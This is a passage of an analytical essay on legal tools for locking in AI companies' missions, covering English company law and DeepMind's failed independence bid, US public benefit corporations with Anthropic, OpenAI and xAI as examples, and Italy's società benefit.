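Under section 22(3), an entrenched clause cannot prevent an amendment that all the members agree to. Suppose a company's charter requires a university to approve any change of purpose. If the university is not a member, the shareholders can, on the wording of the Act, unanimously amend the charter to remove its role. If the university holds even one share, a unanimous vote requires its agreement. A founder who wants an outside guardian can therefore prevent this by making the guardian a member.

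For the same reason, entrenchment is useless against a parent that owns every share. The parent is the only member, so it can meet any majority the charter requires.

Parliament also passed a rule, section 22(2), that would let a company entrench a clause only at its formation or with every member's agreement, but it has never taken effect. Better Regulation's *Article 3 Provisions of the Companies Act 2006 coming into force* shows that the order that brought most of this part of the Act into force in 2009 covers only the section's other three subsections, and the government's online text of the *Companies Act 2006* lists section 22 as only partly in force. An existing company can therefore apparently entrench its mission with the usual 75% of votes. This helps founders who decide to do this after formation, if they still have the votes.

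### The sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Early investors, including the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, made a return of about 5,000%, far more than they could have made by selling shares in a community interest company (CIC).

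DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control before they sold the company. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers drew up and both sides signed in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the board had solid legal backing, and another source said that all three founders sat on it. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and neither company had published the members' names.

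That backing may not have been solid. A contract binds only its parties, and normally only they can enforce it or agree to end it. If the parties were only Google and DeepMind, Google controlled both sides from the day of the sale. It could have appointed new directors to DeepMind, who could then have agreed to cancel the contract. But if the founders had signed in their own names, they could have sued to enforce it.

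It was also unclear when the board's authority would begin, because it depended on AGI and researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Until then, the board would have little to do, and Google could decide how much money DeepMind received, which of its products to use and whom to put in charge.

The founders had their best chance to secure stronger legal protection for DeepMind's purpose in 2013, before the sale to Google. Hassabis spent much of that year negotiating with Google and, according to Hodson, did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. The company could have entrenched a purpose clause in its charter and issued one share to an independent foundation. Google could then have bought all the other shares without gaining the power to delete the clause, though it might have offered less or walked away. After the sale,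 the founders were asking Google to give up control it already had.

### The plan for a "Global Interest Company"

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent, Alphabet, which could hold businesses such as self-driving cars as separate companies. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of them. Alphabet executives, including the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, opposed this because they considered AI too strategically important to let go. They also argued that a self-driving car business could expect many customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

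Becoming another Alphabet subsidiary would not have locked in a mission, since Alphabet would still have owned the shares. In late 2016 DeepMind's leaders had a more ambitious plan for a "Global Interest Company" limited by guarantee, and outside backers pledged money to support it. Sebastian Mallaby covers these years in *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography of Hassabis. He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so his account is probably a better guide to what Hassabis wanted than to why Google said no.

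A Global Interest Company would have been an ordinary company limited by guarantee with an unusual charter, and its protections would have come from that charter. The name resembles "community interest company", but English law has no form called a global interest company.

The form would have removed Google's main source of power, its shares. With a suitable purpose clause, section 172(2) would have obliged the directors to pursue the mission rather than Alphabet's profits. Alphabet could not have dismissed them unless the charter gave it that right. It also could not have sold DeepMind, or merged it with another research team when a competitor pulled ahead.

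Other risks would have remained. The members could have changed the purpose with 75% of the votes unless they entrenched it, and could have removed even an entrenched clause by agreeing unanimously. No regulator would have checked whether the directors kept to the mission. Registering as a CIC would have solved some of these problems, but the asset lock would have required DeepMind to charge Google, its former parent, full market value for any technology it transferred. Google would have been very unlikely to finance years of research if it then had to pay full price for the results.

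Funding was the largest problem. Hodson reports that in 2017 DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. At that rate, outside backers would have needed to find £2.8 billion over ten years, even if Alphabet had kept buying the same services. The real figure would have been much higher because AI research became far more expensive. From 2020 to 2024, DeepMind had operating expenses of more than $9.6 billion and revenue of more than $7.8 billion, all of it from within Alphabet.

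Outside pledges could have helped the new company start and given it some bargaining power, but they could not have freed it from Google for long. A laboratory that depends on a single company for its income and computers has to take that company's wishes into account, even if that company owns none of its shares. The new company could at least have refused a particular request, and looked for another customer if the relationship broke down.

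### Why the plan needed Google's consent

The founders could have registered a guarantee company in a day or so without asking anyone, but it would have had no business or assets. The existing company had the research, the software and the contracts, and because it had shares, it could not convert into a guarantee company. The founders would have had to transfer the business to the new one.

DeepMind's directors could in principle have signed a contract to transfer it to a new company. If they had sold it for less than it was worth, they would have breached their duty to promote DeepMind's success, which the law measured by the benefit to its only shareholder, Google. If they had asked the full price, the new company would have had to raise the money. Google had paid $600 million for DeepMind before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and would surely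 have wanted much more afterwards. Google could also have dismissed the directors before they signed.

Google's consent would have removed most of these difficulties. A sole shareholder can approve a transfer that would otherwise be a breach of duty, as long as the company can still pay its creditors. But Alphabet's directors would then have had to justify the transfer to Alphabet's shareholders under Delaware law. They could have pointed to the losses Alphabet would no longer have to cover, or to any rights it kept to use the technology. It is harder to see how they could have defended giving away the whole laboratory.

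The founders' bargaining power came mainly from the possibility that they would leave. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and the mission than to Google. Google preferred to have them working in London than for Facebook or Apple. If enough of them had resigned, a new laboratory could have hired them, but it could not have taken DeepMind's software. Leaving would also have been expensive for the founders, because part of their payment from the sale depended on their staying, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the date by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million.

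Loyalty of this kind can persuade an owner to negotiate, but it gives nobody a right to sue, and it fades as people leave or change their minds.

### From the Scottish retreat to the end of the talks

In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told employees at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google. Talks over the separation continued for another four years, during which one part of DeepMind lost the independence it had.

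DeepMind had set up a health division in 2016 and signed agreements with several British hospitals. Suleyman, who led it, promised that patients' data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Because the data were sensitive, he also created an Independent Review Panel. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People who spoke to Hodson said Bracken was concerned that the panel was more for show than for oversight. They also said he had asked for powers like those of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, however, considered the members' freedom to speak publicly a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected.

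In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division. The hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contracts had moved to Google yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It also said the change did not allow Google to use the patient data for other products.

Bracken and Huppert were both partly right. A panel that can speak in public can embarrass a company, and sometimes that is enough. But this panel had no vote on the division's future, and a director's powers would not have changed the result much, since Google could replace directors. The hospitals had the strongest position because Google could not take over their contracts without asking them.

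In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off talks about its independence. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 21 May, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. DeepMind's managers had sought an independent legal structure for years because they considered their research sensitive. Their proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, according to a summary of the same report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

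That board may have given good advice, but it was nearly useless as a mission lock because most of its members worked for the company whose interests it might have had to oppose. The Ethics Board of 2014, whatever its legal weaknesses, at least seems to have included the founders.

DeepMind's attempt failed because Google did not agree to create a guarantee company, not because that legal form was unsuited to DeepMind's mission. In April 2023, under pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team, Google Brain, a merger that an independent DeepMind could have declined.

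### DeepMind's present legal position

DeepMind Technologies Limited is still a British company. Companies House lists one body with significant control over it, an English company called DeepMind Holdings Limited. Since at least November 2019, DeepMind Holdings has held at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors, so it can pass a special resolution without anyone else's vote.

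Large British companies publish a yearly statement of how their directors have fulfilled their duties under section 172. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, which covers 2024, is about a page long. The directors state that they intended to promote the company's long-term success and had regard to the factors listed in section 172(1). They do not mention section 172(2) or any purpose that takes priority over the shareholder's benefit.

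The mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives", does appear under the heading "Reputation, community, and environment". The sentence before it describes the company's business as research and development for other companies in the group. A statement of this kind reports on the directors' conduct and does not create a duty, so DeepMind could remove the mission from the statement next year without amending its charter or asking anyone's permission.

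The statement shows how difficult a separation would be now. Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's entire workforce, so a charity that received all of DeepMind Technologies' shares would own a company with valuable contracts but no employees. In the accompanying accounts, DeepMind's *Strategic Report* lists failure to attract and keep talented staff as a risk to the group's business. Management reports to the Alphabet board on research collaborations, business relationships and compliance, and the company's own directors also receive this information.

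The table compares this arrangement with a guarantee company that had written the same mission into its charter.

| | DeepMind Technologies | Guarantee company with a purpose clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whose benefit the directors must pursue | The shareholder's, with regard to others | The purpose in the charter |
| Who can replace the directors | DeepMind Holdings | The members, or whoever the charter names |
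| Who can change the charter | DeepMind Holdings | 75% of the members' votes, or more if entrenched |
| Who could sell the company | Its shareholder | Nobody, though the directors could sell its assets |
| Where the money comes from | Alphabet | Customers, lenders and donors, perhaps including Alphabet |

DeepMind may eventually stop publishing even the annual statement. According to ICAS's *UK government announces plans to modernise corporate reporting*, the government plans to exempt wholly owned subsidiaries from producing a strategic report, which contains the statement, if a UK parent's reporting covers them. The government has given no timetable. Whether DeepMind would qualify depends on what its English holding company reports. The loss would be small, but outsiders have few other regular sources on how DeepMind's directors understand their duties.

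DeepMind had no legal lock on its independence, so much of it depended on Hassabis, who stayed and gained influence inside Google. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. That may well be true, but Alphabet can replace Kavukcuoglu, and his assurance came with a call to deliver Google's Gemini models quickly.

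On the same day, Jeff Dean, the unit's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving Google to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. He said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply it with computing services, a relationship similar to the one DeepMind's founders had wanted. However, Dean could choose the company's legal form before Google invested.

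## US benefit corporations since 2010 and the AI companies among them

The public benefit corporation (PBC) that Dean chose for Discovery Loop is Delaware's version of the benefit corporation, which US states began to offer in 2010. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are also PBCs. A PBC can sell ordinary shares and pay out all its profits, so it has no asset lock, and by default its shareholders still elect the directors. The statute mainly changes which interests the directors have to weigh. Most of the AI companies' unusual features, such as Anthropic's trust, come from documents that the companies wrote themselves or negotiated with public officials.

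### eBay v. Newmark

Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran Craigslist, a classified advertising website, more as a community service than as a business. Most advertisements were free. They owned a majority of the shares, but in August 2004 the auction company eBay acquired 28.4%. eBay launched a competing site in June 2007, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010), the Delaware court's opinion on the dispute that followed.

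Newmark and Buckmaster, who dominated the board, responded in three ways. First, they changed the elections so that only one of the three directors stood each year. When all three seats were open at once, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the shares could guarantee electing a director by putting all their votes behind one candidate. With one seat open, whoever held a majority of the shares could choose the director. Second, they adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which would let other shareholders buy new shares very cheaply if eBay enlarged its stake or sold it to someone building a large one. Third, they offered one new share for every five held to any shareholder who gave Craigslist first refusal on their shares. eBay declined, and its stake fell just below 25%.

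The court let the staggered elections stand but cancelled the rights plan and the share issue, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The founders had argued that the plan protected Craigslist's culture from whoever might control the company after their deaths. Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010) quotes the court's response that directors cannot use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

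The court did not go as far as requiring Delaware directors to maximise profit, although lawyers often cite the case as proof that they must. It did not order Craigslist to charge for advertisements. Courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, and two founders with a majority could go on giving the service away. But they could not use the company's powers against a minority shareholder for the sake of the site's users. The ruling is more worrying for founders who have sold their majority and want the board to defend the mission for them.

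Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in April 2010, five months before the court ruled, so the case did not cause the new form. But the case gave campaigners a much better example of the problem than they had before.

### The model act

Maryland's law was the first based on a model act that B Lab, the nonprofit behind B Corp certification, promoted to state legislatures. Most states have since passed their own versions of it.

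Under the model act, every benefit corporation must pursue a general public benefit, defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole. It may add specific aims, such as safe AI, but these do not replace the general one. A developer with an excellent safety record would still have to consider the pollution from its data centres. Directors must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment. The act does not rank these interests, though a company may do so in its charter.

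The company must publish an annual report that assesses its performance against a third-party standard, meaning one developed by an independent organisation. But the company chooses the standard and normally assesses itself, and the act requires no audit. B Lab's own standard qualifies, so B Lab had some interest in the success of the law it was promoting.

Anyone who wants to sue the company for neglecting its public benefit must use a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company can bring one itself. Its directors can bring one on its behalf, as can shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the charter names. The court can order the company to do what it promised but cannot award damages. The company's intended beneficiaries have no standing unless the charter names them. An AI developer could give a university or a safety institute the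 right to sue by naming it in the charter, though it would have to persuade its investors first.

### What Delaware's statute requires

Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, wrote its own statute instead of adopting the model act. The statute took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an online law textbook. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter now has eight short sections, numbered 361 to 368.

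The rest of Delaware company law applies to a public benefit corporation (PBC) wherever the PBC subchapter has no rule of its own (section 361). The subchapter does not affect other companies (section 368).

Delaware's section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on almost anyone except shareholders in their role as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, medical, religious and technological effects. The company must also operate in "a responsible and sustainable manner", but it need not meet the model act's test of overall benefit to society and the environment. Founders can therefore define the mission narrowly enough for a court to understand, or so broadly that it would justify nearly any decision.

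Section 363 bars a nonprofit company without shares from merging with a PBC, which prevents a charity's assets from passing to private investors through such a merger. Section 364 requires a PBC to state its status conspicuously on its share certificates.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. A PBC director therefore only has to weigh the public benefit alongside the other interests, whereas an English director whose company has a purpose clause under section 172(2) must try to achieve the stated purpose.

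Section 365 then gives directors strong protection. They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the shareholders and the company if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested. If there is no conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. This can limit directors' personal liability, because Delaware lets a charter excuse them from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

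Suppose a PBC has trained a new model and expects to earn $2 billion by releasing it now, or $1.5 billion if it first spends three months on safety tests. The directors of an ordinary company could choose the tests if they thought an accident would cost the company more than $500 million. A PBC's directors could choose them even if they expected the public to bear the whole cost of an accident. They could also read the safety team's report, discuss it properly and release the model at once. Both choices would probably satisfy section 365, so the statute protects directors who choose the tests but does little to stop others from skipping them.

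Section 366 requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the objectives the board has chosen for the public benefit, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. A charter may require more frequent statements, publication or third-party certification, but by default the public has no right to see the statement. The model act, by contrast, requires companies to publish a report every year.

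### Who can sue

Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Two per cent of a leading AI company is worth billions of dollars. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's valuation in its March funding round at $852 billion, so a plaintiff would have needed about $17 billion of its shares. Anthropic's threshold fell when it listed in November 2026. The company has roughly 17 billion shares, and the public bought about one billion of them in the offering at $83 each. At that price, 2% of all the shares would be worth about $28 billion, but since the listing, shareholders have needed only about 24,000 shares between them to meet the test. Many professional investors and some employees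 own that much.

Shareholders normally have to bring such a claim on the company's behalf, and a separate Delaware rule requires them to have owned shares when the decision was made, so a person who dislikes a decision usually cannot buy shares afterwards and sue over it. Any damages would go to the company. A shareholder who cares only about the public may accept this, but few people will spend millions on a lawsuit that pays them nothing. Section 367 also covers investors who think the board has given the public too much weight, and they have a clearer financial reason to sue.

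### Joining and leaving

An existing company becomes a PBC by amending its charter, as H2O explains. Delaware has made this much easier. In 2013 a company needed approval from 90% of its outstanding shares to become a PBC and two thirds to stop being one. Delaware lowered the threshold for becoming a PBC to two thirds in 2015, and in 2020 it repealed the special rules for both changes. A company can now make either change by the ordinary procedure, in which the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes approve it.

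Delaware's original act also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who objected to such an amendment. They could have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The 2020 reform removed these rights as well.

The change helped large companies with scattered shareholders, which could hardly have reached 90% approval, but it left the form very weak as a mission lock. In Delaware, a buyer with just over half the votes can replace the directors and then drop the public benefit, whereas a British company needs 75% of the votes cast to delete an ordinary purpose clause. Founders who want a stronger lock must write a higher majority into the charter or give someone a veto there.

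### Anthropic

The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. Anthropic thinks this lets its board weigh the wider effects of decisions such as deploying a particular model. Who makes those decisions depends more on the five classes of share that the company created for its listing than on the charter's stated benefit.

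| Class | Holders | Votes | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

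The trust gained its power gradually. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, under which the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It now elects four of seven, including one for whom it needs a committee's consent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to four seats to February 2026.

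For part of that time the trust did not have a working majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, one of the directors it had appointed resigned in May and the seat was still empty in early October. The board could therefore split three against three, in which case the charter gave the casting vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

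Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, as the boards of many Danish foundations do. Danish boards answer to a public authority that can remove members who break the rules, but the trustees have no comparable supervisor. They have a right to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives their directors a chance to object beforehand.

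Outsiders had trouble judging the arrangement because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for about three years. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines the charter, obtained from the state of Delaware, and reports little of importance beyond the majorities needed to change the trust. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, the agreement appeared among the exhibits to Anthropic's stock market filing, which Rijo (2026) lists in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

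Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares probably exist for this purpose. They carry no right to profits, and according to Rijo an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses them. The override guards against trustees who prove foolish or abandon the mission, but it also lets people with large personal holdings in the company overrule the only body designed to have no financial interest in it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces this conflict without removing it.

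The founders' control may end one day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the share, it follows the Class A holders' votes. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually. He also thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The four in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security.

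These arrangements also make it harder for Anthropic to stop being a PBC. The founders' 50.1% would be enough to approve the change under Delaware's default rule, but the board has to propose it first, and four directors chosen by the trust could refuse. The trust's power to block the change comes from its majority on the board, not from Delaware's statute, and would end if the founders and employees used their override.

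The trust has less influence over money. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic and have no general vote, but Google also supplies computing and has promised conditional financing. Zinner found that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. A supplier with no votes could use its contract rights to pressure the company, though Zinner points out that the existence of such rights does not show that anyone has used them.

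### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit had more control over its business than Anthropic's trust has, at least on paper. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but employees revolted, investors objected, and the board could not run the company without its staff. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

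In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a PBC, OpenAI Group, with conventional shares and no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation controls the company through a special right in the PBC's charter to appoint and remove the directors, because 26% of an ordinary vote would not have given it control.

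OpenAI needed to satisfy two state attorneys general before it could do this. US charity law generally requires a nonprofit to keep using its assets for its charitable purpose, and attorneys general enforce that rule for the public. Delaware's had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments, including these:

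- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only that mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, one of them the committee's chair, would not sit on the PBC's board.
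- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than section 365. In the example of the $2 billion model, OpenAI's directors could not lawfully count the $500 million cost of delay against the safety tests. The rule may conflict with section 365, which requires every PBC board to balance shareholders' financial interests with the other considerations it lists. A shareholder could argue that a charter cannot remove one part of a statutory duty. OpenAI could reply that the charter defines the public benefit and may limit the directors' powers, and that Delaware's attorney general accepted the rule. No court has decided the question.

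The overlap between the two boards is a more practical weakness. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors were also directors of the PBC they were supposed to supervise. Requiring two foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board helps, but those two cannot outvote the others. The safety committee is more promising, because its chair does not sit on the PBC's board and the committee has a specific power to stop a release.

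Attorneys general can go to court without owning shares or showing that the company has lost money. However, they are elected politicians with limited staff and many other duties. Their successors may be less interested in AI, or may have their own reasons to treat the company leniently or to attack it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He accused the company and Altman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. According to Michigan Public (2026), he also asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company.

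A jury in Oakland, California, found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. It had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reports. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that this period had expired because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The Daily Journal notes that the judge had twice refused to decide the question without a jury.

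The verdict therefore left open the main question of whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust that he could enforce. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that they did not, because he gave the money without conditions, but the jury never reached that argument. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). Even a ruling in his favour would concern promises made to a charity's donors, so it would not clarify for a PBC's shareholders how far its directors must favour the public.

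OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, the Miami Herald cited reports that it had hired bankers for a listing. A US listing would cut the stake a shareholder needs to sue under section 367 from 2% of the company to $2 million in shares, as it did at Anthropic.

### xAI

The benefit corporation form may achieve little on its own, as Elon Musk's xAI shows. Musk founded the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider its effects on society and the environment. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was pending.

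xAI made no public announcement, and the change became widely known only when the broadcaster CNBC reported it in August 2025. A benefit corporation's customers and the public usually have no right to notice of such a decision, let alone a vote. Nor did xAI have a trust or foundation whose consent it needed. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

The table separates the protections that Delaware's statute provides from those that Anthropic and OpenAI have added.

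| Protection | Where it comes from | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to balance profit and public benefit | Statute | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million in a listed company |
| Report every two years | Statute | Shareholders |
| Choice of four of Anthropic's seven directors | Anthropic's charter and trust | The trustees, partly subject to approval |
| Choice of OpenAI's directors | OpenAI's charter | The foundation |
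| Power to halt an OpenAI release | Commitments to the attorneys general | The foundation's safety committee |
| Safety decisions based on the mission alone | Commitments to the attorneys general | The attorneys general |

### Is the duty enforceable?

Many legal scholars think the directors' duty in benefit corporation statutes is barely enforceable. The people it is meant to help cannot sue, the shareholders who can sue rarely want to, and a court will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. The reporting rules have not made up for this. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it sampled in several states had published the required reports. The sample came from the form's first years and consisted mostly of small companies. A listed AI developer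 with a large legal department would surely do better at filing reports, but it could still set itself easy targets.

Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, partly defended benefit corporation statutes in *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014). He agreed that directors will mostly attend to shareholders, because only shareholders can elect them or take them to court. But he thought the statutes were a modest step forward because they give shareholders who care about more than profit a duty they can enforce. Whether this works depends on who owns the shares. A pension fund might sue over a reckless release that endangered its other investments, while a hedge fund planning to sell next month would have no reason to.

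The statute is also useful without a lawsuit, when a company is being sold. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control of it, they generally have to seek the best price. A PBC's directors can apparently weigh the public benefit as well, and could accept a lower bid from a buyer they trusted. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board would have had stronger legal grounds for rejecting Musk's offer, though shareholders might still have replaced a board that did so.

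Giving the public standing would make the duty stronger, but it would also invite lawsuits from people with other motives. Musk, who said he was defending OpenAI's charitable mission, owned one of its competitors. A company can reduce this risk by choosing which outsider can sue. The model act lets the charter name one. Delaware's statute does not, but a listed PBC could give a safety institute $2 million of its shares, which would let the institute sue over any later decision as long as it held shares worth that much.

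## Italy's società benefit and the laws of Luxembourg and Spain, from 2016

Italy brought the benefit corporation to Europe in 2016. It copied most of the rules from the United States, but gave its competition authority a role in enforcing them instead of relying on shareholders alone. A company that becomes a *società benefit* keeps its existing legal form and can still pay out all its profits. Luxembourg passed a much stricter law in December 2016, under which a minister approves each company and at least half of the share capital earns no dividends. Spain recognised a status similar to Italy's in 2022 but left the checks to later regulations.

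### The Italian law, paragraph by paragraph

The rules take up nine paragraphs, 376 to 384, in article 1 of Law 208/2015, Italy's budget law for 2016.

A società benefit distributes profits like any other company but also pursues one or more aims of common benefit. It must operate "responsibly, sustainably and transparently" towards people, communities, the environment, cultural activities and other interested parties (paragraph 376, reproduced in Felicità Pubblica's *Società benefit*). A common benefit is a positive effect on any of these, or the reduction of a negative one (paragraph 378). Any kind of company can adopt the status, from a small partnership to a listed company (paragraph 377).

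The company writes its aims into the object clause of its charter (paragraph 379), alongside the description of its business. A developer's object might be to build AI models and to publish the results of safety tests on them. An existing company can add such aims by amending its charter, without outside permission. The company may choose to put "società benefit" or "SB" beside its name.

The directors' main duty, set out in paragraph 380, is to balance the shareholders' interests, the common benefit and the interests of the people whom the company affects. The company must also make one or more people responsible for pursuing the common benefit. The law sets no rules on their rank or independence, and companies usually give the job to an insider. An insider knows the business well but has to question the choices of directors who may control their promotion.

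Directors who neglect these duties may be liable under ordinary company law (paragraph 381). The company can claim damages from them. Shareholders in a joint-stock company normally need a fifth of the capital to bring that claim on its behalf, which is ten times Delaware's basic threshold. In a private limited company, a single shareholder can bring it. Outsiders can sue directors only for damage done to them directly. Someone who objects to a reckless model release because of its risks to society in general would struggle to show direct damage.

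Each year the company attaches an impact report to its accounts and publishes it on its website, if it has one (paragraphs 382 and 383). The report covers what the directors did towards the company's aims, what hindered them, and the goals for the next year. It also includes an assessment of the company's impact against an external standard. The standard must come from a body that the company does not control, and must cover governance, workers, other stakeholders and the environment. The company makes this assessment itself, and the law does not require an audit.

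These four areas fit an AI developer rather badly. It could score well on all of them by paying its staff generously and buying renewable electricity, even if it had done little to make its models safe. If its charter named safety as an aim, it would have to describe its progress on safety, but it could choose how to measure it.

### What Italy took from American law

The Italian legislature drew on both the model act and Delaware's statute. *Dalla benefit corporation alla società benefit* (De Donno, 2018) describes the Italian law as only partly following the US model. The table shows where each rule has a counterpart.

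| | Model act | Delaware | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit in the charter | General; specific aims optional | At least one specific | At least one specific |
| Directors' task | Consider the interests affected | Balance them | Balance them |
| Report | Yearly, public | Every two years, to shareholders | Yearly, public |
| External standard | Required | Optional | Required |
| Person responsible for the benefit | Usually optional | Not required | Required |
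| Special lawsuit over the benefit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authority named to enforce it | None | None | AGCM |

Italy thus combined Delaware's requirement for specific aims with the model act's heavier reporting, but left out Delaware's strong protection for directors' balancing decisions. Italian directors have to rely on courts' general reluctance to second-guess business decisions. The difference may be small in practice, because courts review those decisions only if somebody sues.

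### Why a competition authority?

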